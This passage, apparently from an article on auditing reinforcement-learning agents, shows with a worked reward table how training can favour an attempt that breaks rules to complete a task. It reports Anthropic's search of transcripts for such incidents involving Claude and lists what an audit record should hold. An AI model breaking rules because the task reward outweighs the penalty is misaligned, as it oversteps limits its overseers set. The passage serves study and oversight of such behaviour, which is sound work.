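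Component records could help trace such behaviour back to training if the training reward had named parts. Suppose completing a task earns 1 point and staying within the rules earns 0.3. In a group of four attempts, one breaks a rule and succeeds, while the other three obey the rules and fail. The totals are 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, with an average of 0.475.

| Part of the reward | Rule-breaking attempt, compared with the average |
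|---|---|
| Completing the task | +0.75 |
| Staying within the rules | −0.225 |
| Total | +0.525 |

Training would encourage the rule-breaking attempt, and the log would show that the reward for completing the task outweighed the penalty. When Anthropic looked for this kind of cause in reinforcement learning transcripts, it found biased reasoning that did not become more common during training. Anthropic took this as a sign that the training tasks did not directly encourage such reasoning, and it found no single root cause. With component records, its researchers could also have compared the rewards of attempts with and without biased reasoning.

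Such records would not show whether Claude recognised a website as real or misunderstood an instruction. They could show how a tendency arose, but not what triggered it in a particular case. If nobody scored compliance with the rules, the log would record the rule-breaking attempt simply as a success.

### What an audit record should contain

A record should let someone else repeat the comparison and see where it might be wrong. The table shows a record for the earlier example of a lander that fired its main engine. The accuracy checks and gaps are also invented.

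| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and situation | Network version, simulator version, saved state |
| Components | Exact formula for each, including that "crash" covers leaving the screen |
| Weights | Those in use at this decision, and any changes during training |
| Action and alternatives | Fired main engine; compared with doing nothing (second best) and firing the left engine |
| Differences from doing nothing | Speed +6, crash +3, tilt +1, fuel −4, distance −2.5 |
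| Accuracy checks | 2,000 simulated runs of each action: crash difference +2.4, speed difference +5.8 |
| Use in training | All five components trained the agent; the simulated runs did not |
| Known gaps | No component for smooth flight; no tests in strong wind |

For a reward model, the record also needs the prompt, both responses, the gating weights, any length correction, and the results of validity tests on each head. For an actor-critic agent, it should include how often the critic's preferred action matches the actor's.

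The main reason for an action can depend on which alternative it is compared with, so an auditor who tried several comparisons and reported only the most flattering one could mislead readers with accurate numbers. Setting the rule for choosing alternatives in advance is safer, such as using the second-best action and whichever action the reader expected.

The accuracy checks should include cases where the estimates are wrong. If the simulation had given a fuel difference of −9 instead of −4, the composite values would have favoured doing nothing, and the auditor would have to report that the agent based its choice on a bad forecast.

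Developers should save these entries while the agent runs, since they may not learn of an incident until much later. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the model also had internet access. It found the fourth incident in that set in August, seven months after it happened, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An audit log should therefore list the runs it covers and the runs with missing entries, so reviewers know where else to look.
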